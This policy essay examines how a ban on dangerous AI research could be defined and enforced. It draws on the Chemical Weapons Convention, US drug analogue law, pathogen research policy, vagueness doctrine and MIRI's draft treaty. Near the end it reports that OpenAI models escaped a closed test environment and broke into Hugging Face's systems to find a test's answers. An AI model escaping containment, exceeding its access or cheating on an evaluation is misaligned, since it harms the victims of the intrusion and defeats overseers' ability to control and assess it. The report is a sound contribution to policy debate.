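Nvidia had two advantages that a regulator would lack. It designed both the chips and their software, and it had to recognise only one well-known calculation. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* describes an early report of high mining speeds that apparently involved a different cryptocurrency, which the limiter did not cover. AI training takes many more forms than Ethereum mining, so it would be a much less distinct target for a limiter. However, a government could inspect a large data centre, while Nvidia could not inspect cards in people's homes.

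### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their code, training data and weights, and customers may not want anyone reading their conversations with a model. Simple sensor readings avoid much of this problem. Rahman and Tajdari needed measurements such as power, temperature and memory use, but none of the content.

More detailed measurements can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed the design and weights of neural networks. Their probe took about 10 million samples a second, but their classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many. An agreement could therefore limit inspectors to a lower sampling rate, which should reveal less.

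Checking code or conversations requires stronger protection for confidential information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways for hardware to confirm facts about a job without showing the inspector the customer's code or data. The Oxford report suggests that countries build a data centre that all of them verify, where they could run checks on confidential information. Scher would have an AI reviewer report only possible violations and call in a person when necessary.

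Dean and Larsen's logs would omit the transcripts of customers who have paid for their data not to be stored. This protects those customers but leaves reviewers with less evidence about what the computing was for. Scher also warns that governments could misuse monitoring of research for political repression or for suppressing legitimate work. That danger is greatest for systems that read content, which a ban on AI research would also need most.

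## Writing a rule when no technical line is exact

Sensors and code reviewers can only check for what a law has described, and nobody has yet described dangerous AI research exactly. Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty with chemical weapons, drugs and pathogens. Chemists can always make a new poison or drug, and biologists can alter a virus in more ways than any regulation could name, so the laws prohibit things their drafters could not list.

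### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines its subject mainly by purpose. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

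Under the criterion, a waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces did this.

The treaty does have lists of chemicals, called Schedules, but the Parliament of Canada's copy of the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Whether a chemical is legal therefore depends on its purpose. Governments and inspectors use the Schedules to identify which chemicals need routine checks and how closely inspectors should watch them. The guidelines in *Annexure on Chemicals*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, cover even chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities.

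Under this division, a chemical weapon is illegal even if the list doesn't yet include it. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the Schedules did not include it, but the treaty already prohibited its use as a weapon. Member states added Novichok agents to the strictest Schedule in 2019. Changing the Schedules is fairly easy. A change passes without a conference to amend the treaty if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days.

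People can lie about their purposes, so the drafters added the test of types and quantities. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes it as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. A laboratory that says it is developing antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent, but a full storage tank would be inconsistent with that purpose.

The criterion can also cover too much. The United States copied it into criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as chemical warfare, though the statute's wording seemed to cover it.

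A similar definition for AI would prohibit large training runs except for permitted purposes. The quantity test would help much less, because a company with millions of customers has a peaceful reason to own a hundred thousand chips. The purpose test would also help less, because AI companies openly intend to build better AI and sell it to civilian customers such as hospitals, while nerve gas has no such market.

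### Drug analogues

The United States lists illegal drugs in schedules of its own. In the 1980s chemists began selling slightly altered versions that the schedules did not name, so Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986. It treats a substance intended for human consumption like a listed drug if it resembles one closely enough. In practice, prosecutors have to prove two things:

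- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules;
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is similar or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it will be.

Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. He labelled the products as not for human consumption, and on some labels he claimed that they contained no analogues of listed controlled drugs. The judge told the jury that McFadden only had to know he was distributing a substance with the relevant effects and intend people to consume it, and the jury convicted him.

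In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if they didn't know what it was, or that the defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even if they didn't know the law. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) suggested that the ruling could make convictions harder to obtain.

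Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always suffice, because someone can know what a little-known drug is without knowing that the law controls it. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants is a controlled substance, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone (it is hydrocodone).

The analogue law works best against people like McFadden, whose own advertising compared his products to illegal drugs, and worst when experts disagree about similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a drug called AET, partly because chemists could not agree whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug. Schedules are more predictable, and officials can eventually add a new drug to them. They listed two of McFadden's ingredients in October 2011, a few months after his sales, but the vaguer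 analogue law already covered those sales.

An AI law could borrow this arrangement by naming certain prohibited models and extending the ban to models that closely resemble them in both construction and ability. This law would stop a company from escaping the ban by trivially changing a banned model, but it would not cover a new kind of model that is just as dangerous.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

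US policy on pathogens is a closer parallel to a ban on AI research because it regulates experiments whose results nobody knows in advance. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a review article, traces the policy to publications in 2012 about making a deadly but poorly transmissible human pathogen spread more easily. Since then, the government has repeatedly redefined which research is of concern.

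| Version | Research covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause on new funding | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the airways, in mammals | Funding agency |
| 2017 guidance | Work with enhanced pathogens that are likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Funding agency or its department |
| 2024 policy | Work with a listed agent and a listed outcome; also work that creates or enhances pathogens with pandemic potential | Funding agency |
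| 2026 policy | Work with any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Funding agency, advised by one federal review body |

The U.S. Government (2014) named three groups of viruses, so researchers could easily tell whether the pause might apply to them. But the definition was both too broad and too narrow. According to an official question-and-answer document from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, the pause covered any influenza virus, not only the highly dangerous strains. It did not cover virus families outside the three groups. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let 10 of them continue.

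ASPR's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) stopped listing pathogens by name and described the danger instead. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and likely to cause serious illness or death. The guidance excluded natural strains, and said that surveillance and vaccine production did not create "enhanced" pathogens. These exclusions let many researchers quickly tell that the policy didn't cover their work. Other researchers had to rely on a definition that used the word "likely" four times without specifying a probability. GAO complained in 2023 that officials had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant either.

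The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) brought back lists. To fall into the first of its two categories, research must involve an agent from one list and have an expected outcome from another, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*. Texas Tech University's guide to the second category includes examples of work that would not usually need extra oversight. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific".

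That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the policy. Experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NIH gave researchers until June 30 to identify any of their projects that met the definition, and said it would not consider exceptions.

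NIH's staff and leadership then disagreed about how to apply it. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reports that staff identified projects that might be covered and removed those they judged harmless, but NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. Treatment Action Group, an HIV and tuberculosis treatment advocacy group, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), republished from the WeChat account 科技导报, the suspensions may have held up research that was not high-risk, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

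#### The 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a move from a list to a "risk-based approach". It covers seven research outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of these outcomes if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that "could potentially" do these things needs an outside review first.

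Researchers must therefore distinguish a substantial risk from a potential one. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but "substantial" has no similar definition. If a project crosses the boundary while it is under way, its leader must stop and notify officials within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the change can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

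Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology feared that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

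A funder can use such loose terms because it can refuse money without proving that anyone did anything wrong, and applicants can ask before they start. Constant revision of the definition has done as much damage as its wording. Laboratories had a year to prepare for the 2024 definition, which the government then abandoned.

### Fair notice and *Johnson v. United States*

A criminal law must be more precise than a funding policy. Under the US Constitution, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that police, prosecutors and judges can apply it arbitrarily.

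The Supreme Court struck down a provision on these grounds in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), eight days after *McFadden*. The provision counted any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony. Under federal law, people with three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences faced at least 15 years in prison if they illegally possessed a gun.

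To apply this clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing the defendant's earlier crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was high enough. They did not consider what the defendant had actually done. Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes included possession of a short-barrelled shotgun, and how dangerous that is depends on who has the gun and how they keep it. The Court had already tried to interpret the clause in four cases, and lower courts still disagreed about it.

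The ruling did not require legislators to use numbers. The Court said it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Juries routinely decide whether a driver was reckless, because witnesses can tell them how fast the car was going and who was on the road.

Knowledge requirements also help. In *McFadden*, the Court repeated its earlier view that they reduce concerns about vagueness, narrow a prohibition and limit prosecutors' discretion. A defendant who knows all the relevant facts has at least had a chance to think about the law. But knowledge helps only if the law makes clear which facts matter. A developer may know that a model cut a month of experiments to ten days and still not know whether this legally counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

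### A ban that covers recklessness

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, as Reason points out. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists a 20-year maximum sentence for individuals, which it compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

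American law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a company trains a model without knowing whether it will be able to automate AI research, and it turns out it can. The company's engineers surely realised this might happen, since they were trying to build a more capable model than the last one. Almost every frontier developer would be in this position, so requiring recklessness narrows the offence much less than requiring knowledge does.

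If the law requires proof of knowledge, a company could escape liability by not testing its models. Courts already treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, but prosecutors have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. It might be better to require specified tests, punish people who skip them, and reserve long prison sentences for those who keep working on a model after it fails. American courts tolerate vaguer wording in civil regulation than in criminal law, so civil fines could cover the less certain cases.

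A court might still uphold the bill's main trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. "Greatly" is no vaguer than "substantially similar" in the drug law, and the test concerns a real system that experts can examine. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is more open to challenge. Like the clause in *Johnson*, it requires a judge to imagine a course of events and decide how likely it must be. The drafters could delete the phrase and rely on their list of six traits.

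### Licences, annexes and safe harbours

A licensing law can make the offence easy to identify and leave the difficult judgment to officials. The law sets a low, measurable threshold, such as an amount of training compute, and makes it an offence to cross it without a licence. Developers can easily tell whether they have one. Officials apply the vague standard to each application before anyone has done anything irreversible. Harmless projects also face paperwork and delay, much as software verifiers that reject whatever they cannot prove safe also reject some safe programs.

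The line or the list of covered activities can go in an annex that officials may revise without new legislation, as with the chemical Schedules. American criminal law allows this within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of controlled substances, because Congress had specified when this was justified. An AI agency with the power to change a compute threshold would need similar instructions from Congress.

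Safe harbours describe activities that the ban definitely does not cover. They work best when an outsider can check whether an activity qualifies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, producing a listed chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not make a factory a weapons plant if the chemical makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product and the factory accepts inspection. An exemption for "safety research" gives much less certainty, because a developer can call almost anything safety research.

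#### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that uses all these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines limits on computation with a ban on certain research.

| What the draft measures | Level | Consequence |
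|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Training compute | More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Post-training | More than 10^23 | Prohibited |
| Linked chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Registration and monitoring |

The chip limit makes the training limits harder to evade. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A secret cluster just below the chip limit could do some unmonitored training but could not realistically break the main ban.

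MIRI's separate limit on post-training addresses a gap in the European rules. Assuming the same utilisation, the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about 2 × 10^23 operations. This is twice MIRI's limit but falls below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

Compute limits weaken as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in about four and a half years a run of 10^22 operations will match a run of 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This restriction is much vaguer, but the compute limits make its mistakes less harmful, because a small team that secretly discovers a better method still cannot legally use it in a large run.

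A technical body set up by the treaty would interpret and update the research category, and could grant exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. These powers would make the treaty flexible but leave researchers dependent on the body's judgment. Each country would also have to turn the treaty into domestic law, the step that gave rise to *Bond*, and the rules on fair notice would apply to individuals under that law.

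The limits are very low by current standards. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, used about three times the maximum computation allowed. The draft would be far too strict for a government that wanted only to slow the largest companies, but a government that shared MIRI's fears would see the safety margin as the draft's main advantage.

### Who decides doubtful cases

OpenAI promises in its policy on dangerous capabilities to halt development if a model reaches the policy's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

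Nolan (2026), in a Fortune article on whether OpenAI had crossed its own limits, describes two capabilities, either of which meets the threshold. One is independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. The other is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model appeared to qualify. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on "a plain reading". But he also noticed a possible loophole. The first test refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have included the most severe kind, which give an intruder control of a computer's operating system.

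OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

A similar dispute arose in February, when critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex required extra safeguards because OpenAI had rated its cyber abilities High. OpenAI replied that its policy required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The policy could be read either way, and OpenAI itself decided which reading applied.

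The facts of the July incident were unusually clear, and better wording might have removed the doubt about severity. But another ambiguity would probably have appeared, and the company would have decided for itself whether it had to stop work. An outside body applying the same wording would have given an answer that both OpenAI's critics and its investors could use. That body would need access to the models, a deadline, and the power to order a pause while it decided.

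The 2026 pathogen policy offers a partial model. Its review body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and must publish a yearly report. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the policy did not apply to them, which discourages them from interpreting the policy in their own favor. The body's independence is less certain, because the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts.

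### Three drafts applied to five jobs

The table applies three real proposals to ordinary work: the American pause on AI trained with 10^25 or more operations, the bill's trait about AI research, and Ban RSI's rule against using models stronger than today's for such research.

The pretraining run uses 5 × 10^25 operations, and its engineers use only today's models. The weather simulation uses conventional physics-based methods. The last three jobs use the same new model, which is stronger than today's models. Its developer finished it before any ban began. In the fourth job, agents choose and run 10,000 experiments of 10^21 operations each. The fifth is interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. "Missed" means only that the draft does not cover the job, which may be the right result.

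| Job | 10^25 operations | "Automate or greatly accelerate" | Today's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | **Caught.** It uses five times the limit. | **Unclear.** Nobody can test the model until it exists. | **Missed.** Companies may build stronger models with today's tools. |
| Weather simulation | **Missed.** It trains no model. | **Missed.** It cannot do AI research. | **Missed.** It involves no AI. |
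| AI-assisted compiler tuning | **Missed.** It uses a model without training one. | **Unclear.** The answer depends on whether "system" means the model or this particular tool. | **Unclear.** A faster compiler helps AI research and most other software. |
| Agents running AI experiments | **Missed.** No single model reaches the limit. | **Caught.** The agents are automating research. | **Caught.** A stronger model is doing AI research. |
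| Interpretability research with a strong model | **Missed.** It trains no large model. | **Unclear.** A harmless use does not matter if the model itself has the trait. | **Unclear.** The safety exemption requires that the work "clearly" not make AI more powerful. |

The weather simulation falls outside the first draft only because the threshold applies to training. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach 10^25 in about four months, so a limit on any large computation would stop forecasters too. The experiments together use 10^25 operations, but they fall outside the draft because the threshold applies to each model separately. Applying it to the total would cover the experiments, but it would also cover a company that trained thousands of small, unrelated models for its customers.

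A law that combined the first and third drafts would catch both the pretraining run and the agents, but would leave two doubtful cases, compiler work and interpretability research. An annex could settle many compiler projects in advance, for example by exempting work on compilers that do not produce code for AI chips. Interpretability is harder to exempt as a category, because a discovery about how a model works may also help developers improve it. An outside reviewer would have to consider those projects one at a time, and review them again when the results came in.
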